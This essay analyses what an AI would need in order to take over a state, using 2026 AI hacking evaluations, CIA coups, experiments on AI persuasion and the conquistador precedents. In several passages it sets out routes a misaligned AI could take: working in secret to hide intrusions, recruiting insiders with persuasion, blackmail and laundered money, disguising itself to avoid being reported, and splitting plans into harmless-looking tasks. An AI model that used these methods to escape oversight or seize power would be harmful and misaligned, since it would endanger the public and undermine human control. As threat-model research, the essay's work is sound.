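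F also differs between an AI acting on its own and one helping a human attacker. If a criminal rents a hundred instances, they don't have to hide the attack from him, so F is 1 and the attack takes 20 hours instead of 83 days. On this model, a person misusing an AI is a hundred times faster than the same AI working in secret with F at 1 percent. An AI that had escaped human oversight would have the same advantage.

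The study assumes that each instance has roughly the range of abilities a human has, including long-term planning, on the grounds that constantly outwitting human defenders requires near-human intelligence. It also assumes that nobody has trained the AI specially for hacking. An ordinary person would need more hours than a professional hacker, so the workload should be higher, but the study ignores this difference and describes the result as a worst case. Current models don't fit the assumption of human-like abilities well, because they are much better than most people at finding flaws in code and may be worse than a human team at keeping a year-long operation together. A single value of V can't describe a system that is a thousand times faster at one task and no faster at another.

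The six-minute figure also leaves out waiting, because the formula treats all of T as working time. The SolarWinds malware stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation, and the hackers had to wait for customers to download it. A thousand instances also can't always divide a job between them, since some steps depend on the results of others. T is therefore better read as the minimum time the labour would take than as a forecast of the attack's length.

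### What models could do by the end of 2026

The study described AI that did not exist in 2023. By 2026, tests and real attacks had provided direct evidence to compare with that description.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compiled the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The report combined about fifteen benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so progress in finding them was harder to judge. Companies with access to the model reported far more flaws than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl,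 a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break through from start to finish. Its original corporate range has 32 steps. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete this range, and reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. The institute later reported that by May a newer version had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and had become the first model to complete its industrial range. Both ranges simulated small networks without active defenders, and the model started with access to the network.

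The institute then built a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, and its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

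This is strong evidence that a model can do the technical core of an intrusion alone, but weaker evidence that it can do an APT's whole job. As Thesis9 explains, Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching and responding, so it could not test whether the models would stay hidden. A configuration mistake gave them more internal access at the start than the institute intended, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network was also smaller than most companies'. The time the institute spent building the range does not show how long human attackers would take, though some news coverage compared those five months with the five-hour run. Still, the institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

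Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used a different test on real software and hardware, suggests what the limit of AI hacking ability was a little earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". State hackers attacking a well-defended target may face problems closer to the Elite ones.

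Meanwhile, real attackers had used weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. A political activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic believes each campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. An attack's sophistication is therefore no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

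The state operator appears to belong to Midnight Blizzard, another name for Cozy Bear, the group behind SolarWinds. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly connected with Ukraine and military drones, and its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions. Among the criminals, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters collective broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That is close to the number of organizations Cozy Bear chose to spy on through SolarWinds, although stealing customer data is a much shallower intrusion than reading an organization's email for a year.

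Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse. It did not measure how many hours a human team would have needed. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. But none of the hacking operations used Anthropic's strongest models, so the report probably understates what was technically possible by the autumn.

### What lone users still lack

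"As good as a state hacking unit" becomes a poor description of a dangerous AI once a lone criminal can use AI to run a campaign that used to take a team. AI now supplies much of the skill and labour that the phrase implied. State units and lone criminals still differ in what they can reach, how long they can keep going and what they can do with the results.

A state can do more with stolen information than a lone attacker can. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organizations in early 2026. In less than two months, the attacker compromised hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizen records. A foreign intelligence service could use such records for years to identify officials or find people worth recruiting, while a lone attacker can sell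 or publish them. The state behind Midnight Blizzard also has factories and an army that can use stolen drone designs. An AI acting alone would be closer to the lone attacker's position, unless it could find people to act on what it learned.

Most lone users can now also do the less advanced work of state units. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency, the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits Anthropic's finding about labour better than the idea that everyone now has a weapon like Stuxnet.

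The strongest models can do more, but their developers restrict access to them. OpenAI offers the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still gets through. Models that anyone can download also catch up. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and expected them to match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. A misaligned model inside its developer's own systems would not have to get past the restrictions on customers.

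Now that this ability has spread beyond a few states, researchers have many more attempts to study. If thousands of people can run campaigns that once took an APT, and none of them gains control of a state, then hacking at that level is probably not enough for a takeover. This evidence is limited, partly because most criminals want money rather than control of a government. States hold back for fear of retaliation, so their record may understate what they could do. The evidence also covers only abilities that attackers already have, so researchers can infer little from it about what thousands of instances of an unreleased model could do together.

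### Defenders use the same models

Attackers need to be more capable when defenders use AI well. Defenders have an advantage in that they can search their own code before anyone attacks it. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws reported by 21 major organizations, many of which were using Mythos Preview to secure their software. The count for May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. The AI Security Institute ran a range of models against a test version of its own research platform for two weeks, and found and fixed several real problems.

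A flaw remains useful to attackers until the people running the software install the fix. IAPS cites data showing that the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. In a 2024 survey of organizations that run industrial equipment, only 15 percent installed fixes at least monthly. Many of them cannot easily shut down a water plant or a power station to update it. Publishing more fixes may even help attackers target these organizations, because attackers can study each fix to learn what was wrong.

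Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers in how they use AI models. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected attacks to grow because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If a defender's agent shuts down the wrong server, it causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, while an attacker can tolerate many such mistakes. Software makers were then issuing fixes at record rates. Experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks, but the NCSC reported a marked rise two months later.

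The ability needed to hack "a state" is therefore rising for some targets and falling for others. A large software company that searches its own code with the best models and installs every fix within hours may be harder to break into than it was in 2024. A hospital or local water company with the same staff and equipment as in 2024 is easier to break into, because its attackers have improved. A takeover attempt could start with the easy targets, but controlling a country would probably also require access to its military and security networks, which have better-funded defenders. Earlier state operations did reach some of these networks. The Pentagon, for example, was among the SolarWinds victims.

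### From hacking a state to controlling it

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is a useful test because the attacker had some of the world's best hackers and took territory from another state. Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed. Russia relied on local allies who organized protests around government buildings, soldiers without insignia who supported them, and a referendum that Moscow coordinated. The hackers worked separately against the rest of Ukraine and did not bring it under Russian control.

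Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating an opponent, eroding its strength, and overthrowing its government. He concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. Takeover is closest to overthrow, so on this view even excellent hackers could not achieve it through cyber operations. His conclusion is based on human operations, and an AI that could run thousands of careful intrusions at once might erode a state much faster than Russia eroded Ukraine, but it would still have to gain control of the weakened government.

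If an AI could read every ministry's email and switch off the power at will, the army, the police and the tax office would still answer to the government, and engineers would be working to restore the power. To rule, the AI would need officials and soldiers to obey it, or machines that could do their jobs. It might use stolen secrets to blackmail officials, or stolen money to pay people. $1.5 billion would pay 10,000 people $50,000 a year for three years, if the AI could launder the money and find that many people willing to work for it. Hacking could supply the secrets and the money, but recruiting people and keeping them loyal take different skills, and the hackers' record contains little evidence about those.

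The distance between hacking a state and governing it also depends on how much of the state runs without people. In 2015 the Ukrainian power companies recovered quickly because their Soviet-era equipment still had manual controls and their staff knew how to use them. A country would lose much more to the same intruder if its grid, weapons and administration all ran on software and nobody could take over by hand. In today's states, an intruder with the abilities of the best hacking units could do serious damage and steal a great deal, but would still be a long way from governing.

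## Intelligence services

An AI that had stolen money and secrets would still need people to act for it. Intelligence services have long experience of getting people to act for them. They spread rumours that weaken a government, recruit officials who pass on documents, and sometimes help a new government into power. Much of this work is talking and writing to people, so a language model looks well suited to it. It is also one of the few human precedents for which someone has counted the failures as well as the successes.

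### How often covert regime change worked

For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched American archives for every US attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She found 6 overt attempts and 64 covert ones, in which the United States tried to hide its role. The covert methods included sponsoring coups, aiding dissidents and trying to assassinate leaders. A US-backed government took power in 25 of the 64 covert cases. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, gives success rates of 39 percent for covert attempts and 66 percent for overt ones, though the second figure is based on only six cases.

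Success varied a lot with the method and the target. Support for foreign dissidents toppled the government only about 10 percent of the time, according to Downes and O'Rourke in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*. Attempts to assassinate leaders repeatedly failed, while coups worked better. The first 18 attempts to overturn hostile communist governments all relied on dissidents, and all failed. The United States did best against weak democracies that were already its allies. An AI with the abilities of the Cold War CIA would therefore probably have much worse odds than 39 percent against a strong, alert state.

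The 39 percent figure measures only whether the new government took office. Over the following decade, the new governments were no less likely to have military disputes with the United States than governments it had left alone. They also did not trade more with it or vote with it more often at the United Nations. Downes and O'Rourke found that nearly half of all leaders imposed from outside later lost power by force. Civil war and mass killing were also more common in the targeted countries, especially where the original government survived. An AI that put its own candidate in office would have the same difficulty, because the new ruler would have his own aims and rivals.

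The United States could also keep trying after a failure, because none of the governments the CIA targeted could shut the agency down. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. An AI whose plot was discovered might not get a second attempt, so it would need either a better chance of success per attempt than the CIA had or somewhere safe to run afterwards.

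### Iran in 1953

The best-known success is the overthrow of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq, in August 1953. American officials feared that Iran would otherwise fall under Soviet influence. Much of the evidence comes from a secret history by Donald Wilber, one of the operation's chief planners. Byrne (2000) describes it as essentially an after-action report, and Wilber had some reason to make the CIA look effective. Wilber's account is difficult to check because, according to Scott Koch's later CIA history, *Zendebad, Shah!* (1998), the agency destroyed most of its operational files in 1962 during a routine office cleaning.

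The CIA gave its Tehran station $1 million, roughly $12 million in today's money, to bring Mossadeq down in any way it could. *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (Gasiorowski, 2000) describes a plan in which leading clerics would create a political crisis and members of parliament whom the CIA had "purchased" would then vote Mossadeq out. But Mossadeq closed the parliament in late July, and the clerics would not commit. The CIA also spent almost three weeks pressing the Shah, Iran's monarch, to support a coup. Someone betrayed the plot, and the first attempt failed on the night of 15 August. Most of the Iranian participants went into hiding, and the Shah fled the country.

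Four days later, crowds and soldiers drove Mossadeq from office. Accounts differ on how much the CIA contributed. Gasiorowski credits the agency's team in Tehran, which improvised after the failure. Its Iranian agents publicized the Shah's opposition to Mossadeq, stirred up fear of a communist takeover, and led the crowds. But according to Iran Chamber Society's *History of Iran*, CIA officials were about to flee when several Iranian officers they had recruited took command of a pro-Shah demonstration, "acting on their own". A former CIA officer has argued that two ayatollahs made the coup possible without American help. In all these accounts, Iranians who had followers or troops and their own reasons to act took the decisive steps.

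Events a year earlier suggest that the Shah's authority was not enough to replace Mossadeq without crowds to back it. In July 1952 Mossadeq resigned in a dispute over control of the army, and the Shah appointed a new prime minister. According to Koch, Mossadeq's supporters then held the streets of Tehran for five days, while the new prime minister could not organize any demonstrations of his own. The Shah gave in and reappointed Mossadeq.

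Money paid for propaganda and deputies, and it helped the CIA's candidate, General Fazlollah Zahedi, win friends. An AI might match that spending, since the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from Bybit would cover more than a hundred such budgets. But money could not have created a Shah, or officers whose troops would follow them. Keeping the new government in power also cost more than installing it, since the CIA sent another $5 million two days after the coup. The Shah then ruled as a dictator for a quarter of a century. Gasiorowski's earlier article, *The 1953 Coup d'Etat in Iran* (1987), argues that this produced tensions that contributed greatly to the revolution of 1978–79.

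### Cuba from 1961

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to bring down Fidel Castro. The operation cost many times more than the one in Iran, and the exiles had ships, weapons and months of training. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The CIA could pay for an invasion force, but it had few powerful allies inside Cuba. The Cuban army stayed loyal and no general uprising followed. More air strikes, which defenders of the plan have long blamed President Kennedy for cancelling, might have kept the exiles on the beach for longer but would not have given them supporters in Havana. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the failure also pushed Cuba closer to the Soviet Union and helped bring on the missile crisis of 1962.

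The CIA then tried to find the inside allies it had lacked. The National Security Archive's *The CIA's Covert Playbook in Cuba* (2026) presents declassified records of AMTRUNK, an operation that began in 1963 and aimed to "split the regime" by recruiting senior officials and officers for a coup. After almost three years, the CIA concluded that Cuban intelligence controlled or monitored virtually all of its recruits.

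AMTRUNK shows that the number of recruits can be a misleading measure of success. The operation may have seemed to be going well judging by its number of agents, but most of them were useless or harmful. An AI that recruited people over the internet would face the same problem with fewer ways to check its agents, since it could not watch an agent's house or ask a colleague at an embassy about him. It could compare thousands of messages for inconsistencies more thoroughly than a human could, but a competent security service would try to keep its stories consistent.

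### Why an insider can be worth more than skill

An attacker with an insider's help needs less skill. The hackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout spent months learning to operate equipment that the power companies' own engineers already knew how to use. An insider also has a valid password, knows which files matter, and can explain ideas that nobody has written down. Someone who works in the building can still reach a network that has been disconnected from the internet.

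RAND's 2026 study of how attackers might steal AI research ideas illustrates this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mostly in AI research and security, through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. The participants consistently treated human intelligence, meaning the gathering of secrets through people, as the highest-priority threat. The study lists seven such methods:

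- bribing people or winning their cooperation
- extortion
- seduction
- getting the attacker's own candidate hired
- putting pressure on an insider through an organization
- exploiting former employees
- drawing information out of someone in conversation

Human intelligence ranked high partly because of what the attackers would be after. Unlike model weights, which are huge files, a research idea may fit into a few sentences, and workshop participants thought that some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts also worried a great deal about employees who let something slip by accident. Getting a researcher to talk too freely takes much less persuasion than getting him to betray his employer, so the high ranking does not mean that the experts thought recruitment was easy.

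To recruit a knowing agent, an intelligence officer typically looks for people with access, learns what they want or fear, and builds a relationship before asking for anything illegal. The officer must then keep the agent productive, paid and calm, sometimes for years. Current models can do much of the early work, such as searching public profiles for people with debts or grievances and corresponding with many of them at once. The later stages depend on trust and what the recruiter can offer. A state can promise a new passport and a home abroad, but an AI acting alone would struggle to make that promise believable.

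Some agents volunteer. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who badly damaged American spying in Moscow, offered his services to the Soviet embassy in 1985 because he wanted money. An AI could benefit from volunteers too, but they would need to know that it existed and would pay for secrets.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

The strongest evidence on AI's persuasive ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI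 about something non-political. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with that group.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
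| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No individual human did better than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were poor at telling which partners had made things up. An AI spreading propaganda would apparently lose little persuasive force by lying, at least with people who don't check its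 claims.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large.

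Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

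In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

An intelligence service would often want to hide its attempts to persuade, whereas the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments argued its case openly. A chatbot that had to wait for a subject to come up and then argue subtly would probably have few chances to make the long series of claims that worked in those experiments. Hackers face a similar trade-off between staying hidden and having a large effect. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could decide a close election by shifting their views slightly, but a shift that small would not make a population accept a new ruler.

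### From persuading a stranger to recruiting an agent

A participant who changes her mind about a policy loses nothing, and one who gives away her whole bonus loses £1. An official who agrees to spy may lose his job, his family and his freedom. He also has to keep to his decision for months while hiding it from colleagues, whereas the effects in the experiments mostly disappeared over that time. The 12.9 points are an average movement on a 100-point scale and cannot be converted into a probability that someone will commit treason. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their participants had volunteered, that the conversations were between strangers, and that higher stakes might change the result.

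A recruiter doesn't need to persuade the average person, however. One senior engineer or one colonel may be enough, and an AI could approach far more people than an intelligence service has officers to meet. But people can report an approach. If 2 percent of those approached agreed and 5 percent told their security department, then after 50 independent approaches the AI would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one recruit, but only about an 8 percent chance that nobody had reported it. These percentages are invented, and careful selection of whom to approach could improve both. Still, more approaches bring more exposure, so running thousands of instances helps less here than in searching code for flaws.

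An AI could reduce the danger by hiding what it was. Intelligence services sometimes pose as consultancies or as another country's service, so a security department that received a report might look for the wrong culprit. The AI could also split a plan into tasks that each seem legal, so that the people doing them never had to decide to betray anyone. That would work for renting a warehouse or writing a market report, but not for arresting a president, because the soldiers would know what they were doing and what would happen to them if it failed.

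## Small forces that conquered empires

Between 1519 and 1521, about a thousand Spaniards and roughly a hundred thousand local warriors fought together in Mexico and destroyed the most powerful state in the region. The Spaniards had these allies even though soldiers who join a conspiracy risk their lives and few will do so for a stranger with no office or following.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses this war and two other campaigns to argue that an AI could take over without godlike technology. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples to a view he described in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On that view, an AI would start in a laboratory with almost no resources, so it could win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He argues that the conquistadors also started with almost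 nothing and never had that kind of strength.

### The three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought some of the peoples on his route and allied with others, above all the city-state of Tlaxcala. He then entered the capital as a guest of the emperor, Moctezuma, and later took him hostage. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army.

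In mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, killing several hundred of them. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. The city fell in August.

Francisco Pizarro attacked an even larger empire in 1532, just after a civil war and during an epidemic. With 168 men, he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, gave orders through him for months, and then murdered him. He allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and the Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

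Under a Portuguese plan of 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque was to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing strategic harbours rather than conquering an empire. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, more support from home than the Spaniards had, and local allies. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo counts the plan as complete by 1513, which is generous. Afonso had taken Goa and Malacca by then, but his attack on Aden failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515.

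### Relative and absolute advantage

By Kokotajlo's account, all three commanders had few resources and only a modest advantage, knew little about the places they attacked, and spent much of their time fighting their own side. He rejects the objection that he picked only winners, partly because the three came from the same small region within a few decades.

Kokotajlo thinks technology was important but not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than the Spanish did. He guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the invaders had gained from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for generations, whereas Atahualpa had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro.

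It is hard to derive a fixed capability requirement from the conquests because the argument is about relative advantage, not absolute ability. An AI that could outmanoeuvre a government in 2020 might fail against the same government once officials had their own AI advisers. Kokotajlo expects that an AI somewhat better than the rest could still take over in a world full of other AIs that people control.

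It is hard to say how much better. The Zero Energy results suggest that a lead of a few months can decide the outcome of a hacking task, but nobody has a comparable measure of political cunning.

A modest advantage could be enough for conquest because each success can make the next one easier. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. A force that begins with 500 people reaches 100,000 after fewer than eight doublings. One commenter on the talk compared this to an epidemic. Once the advantage passes some threshold, the final size of the conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. If so, an AI's initial share of the world's money and computers is a poor guide to how much power it could gain.

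### How modest the Spanish edge was

Townsend (2003) argues in *Burying the White Gods* that the Spaniards had a large technological advantage and that some European expedition was bound to defeat the Aztecs eventually. The Aztecs could shoot arrows six times as fast as the Spaniards could fire their guns, but metal armour stopped most of the arrows. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Cortés reported only one Spanish death in several weeks of battles leading up to the siege.

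Townsend counts ships and printing presses as technology. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, three more came in early 1521, and another arrived during the siege. The Spaniards had decades of reports about the Americas from books and letters, while Moctezuma's advisers found nothing about the Spaniards in their own records.

In reply to a similar point, Kokotajlo said that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. These accounts are compatible. Cloth stopped Aztec weapons well enough but not Spanish crossbow bolts, and the Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground but died in large numbers on narrow causeways and in gorges.

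The Spanish edge was therefore overwhelming in some settings and slight in others. Current AI models far outperform people at some tasks and do worse at others, so an uneven edge like this fits them better than a general superiority in cunning would. But it weakens the claim that a modest edge is enough, because an AI whose best abilities were only slightly better than its opponents' would have nothing like the advantage the Spanish had on open ground.

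### The dispute over disease

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected in 2020 that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. On his reading of historians such as Alfred Crosby, smallpox and other Old World diseases destroyed the American empires, and European weapons and strategy mattered relatively little. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed to Africa, where people had resistance to these diseases and Europeans conquered relatively little until the late nineteenth century.

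Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no plague to help him. He also argued that the American cases would be surprising even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 percent. Suppose that a small force could beat an opponent 10,000 times its size. After the epidemic the opponent would still be 1,000 times its size:

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000

Barnett replied that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people does not keep a tenth of its strength, because it loses the ability to coordinate. Commanders die, survivors nurse their relatives or go blind, and nobody tends the crops. People who do not understand the disease may also blame each other for it. Another participant summed up the disagreement in terms that both men accepted. Kokotajlo thought that losing 90 percent of the people meant losing about 90 percent of the power, and Barnett thought it meant losing something like 99.9 percent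 or more. On Barnett's figure, the remaining gap is much smaller:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Odds of ten to one are not very surprising for soldiers with horses and steel against opponents without either.

The 90 percent figure is probably too high for the years of the conquests, since it includes later epidemics. Kokotajlo recalled a loss of about half, comparable to the Black Death in Europe, and predicted that small bands of outsiders had not taken over European states after the plague. Barnett mentioned 40 percent for the Aztecs. The timing in Mexico also supports Kokotajlo's argument, because smallpox arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had won over Tlaxcala and reached the capital. It then killed his allies as well as his enemies, which is why Townsend does not think disease decided the war.

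Kokotajlo and Barnett never agreed. Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. One was a nineteenth-century narrative that predates most modern research. Another, *1493*, gives smallpox a larger role in the fall of Tenochtitlan than Kokotajlo accepts. Barnett still saw disease as the main cause and thought the real lesson was about AI systems using pandemics as a weapon.

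Barnett's case is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic helped to cause the civil war, than for Mexico. Afonso is also a weaker counterexample than he first appears. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman, reports that Europeans of this period built notable land empires only in the Americas. In Asia and Africa, where they had no epidemic to help them, they mostly got small footholds on the coast, such as ports. But many of their Asian opponents also had horses, steel and gunpowder, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of disease and weapons.

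If Barnett is right, the conquests are weak evidence that a small AI with a modest edge could defeat a healthy, organized society. The AI would instead need to be able to cause or exploit a disaster that harms people far more than it harms the AI. An AI cannot catch smallpox, but an outbreak among the people who run its power stations would still harm it.

### Whose conquest it was

Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed about why the Spaniards won, but many historians question whether the Spaniards were the main conquerors. Navarrete (2021), in *¿Qué tipo de guerra fue la llamada conquista?*, estimates that the army that took Tenochtitlan had more than 100,000 fighters, of whom barely 1,000 were Spanish. The Aztecs and their few remaining allies had about 50,000, so they outnumbered the Spaniards by about 50 to 1 but were themselves outnumbered about 2 to 1 by the whole attacking army. Kokotajlo's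 wider ranges allow for roughly equal armies. The military result does not need an extraordinary explanation under either set of figures.

The Spaniards also depended on their allies for food in 25 of the war's 28 months, and Navarrete doubts that they could command the people who fed them. Each of the most important allied states sent at least ten times as many people as the Spaniards had, for its own political reasons. Even the Spanish weapons relied on local help. Mesoamerican carpenters and porters helped build and move the boats that won control of the lake, and horsemen usually charged only after thousands of local infantry had opened the way. Navarrete calls the war overwhelmingly Mesoamerican, with the Spanish presence as the catalyst.

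The historian Matthew Restall has made a similar case in two books. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* shows that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives". *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, according to HistoryNet, describes Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who was very lucky and survived a war among indigenous peoples that he had partly caused. Cañizares-Esguerra, who reviewed the second book, thinks this undermines all existing histories of the conquest, because they assume that Cortés led it.

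Some of the evidence for Spanish cunning is also doubtful. Cortés told his king that he had arrested Moctezuma a week after arriving and then ruled the empire through him for months. Townsend doubts that about 500 men with one translator could have done this in a city of a quarter of a million people that supplied all their food. She thinks the arrest probably came in April 1520, when the rival Spanish force landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. Cortés had a legal motive to claim he had taken control earlier, since the king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or were won in a just war. He was also reporting on his own success, like the CIA planner who wrote the agency's history of the Iranian coup.

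Moctezuma may have had good reason to let the Spaniards into his capital. In Townsend's view, he knew that they won battles in the open. A costly fight near the city would have encouraged his subjects to rebel, even if he had eventually won.

### Why the allies stayed, and what they expected

Winning allies was still difficult, and historians disagree about how the Spaniards did it. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, emphasizes the allies' own plans. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades and saw a chance to overturn the regional order. According to World History Encyclopedia, many local warriors were fighting to escape Aztec tribute.

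Townsend gives more weight to fear. Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards at first, and made peace after Cortés burned more than ten of its villages while their warriors were away. Other towns joined or left depending on how well the Spaniards were doing. Many allies withdrew after a defeat in which the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards. According to Cortés, they returned once a new ship had brought powder and crossbows. If Townsend is right, the technological edge mattered largely because it persuaded allies that the Spaniards would win in the end.

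Nobody had to trick the Tlaxcalans into wanting the Aztecs gone, but they misjudged what the Spaniards would do afterwards. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires took tribute from the cities they defeated but left them to run their own politics, religion and economy. The allies could reasonably expect something similar from a Spanish victory, but Spain was starting to impose direct rule.

That took a long time to become clear. Navarrete (2021) argues in *1521, más allá de México-Tenochtitlan* that it is an exaggeration to treat the fall of one city as the conquest of all Mexico. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government for the rest of the century, and its soldiers fought in further Spanish wars from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Elsewhere the Spaniards at first worked through local nobles and existing systems of tribute. Meanwhile more settlers arrived,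 and epidemics kept killing the local population. Kokotajlo has suggested that disease may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies after the war, even if it did not win the war for them.

The conquest is therefore hard to date. In 1521 the allies were much stronger than the Spaniards and could probably have expelled them. A generation or two later they could not, though perhaps no single event in between had looked like a defeat.

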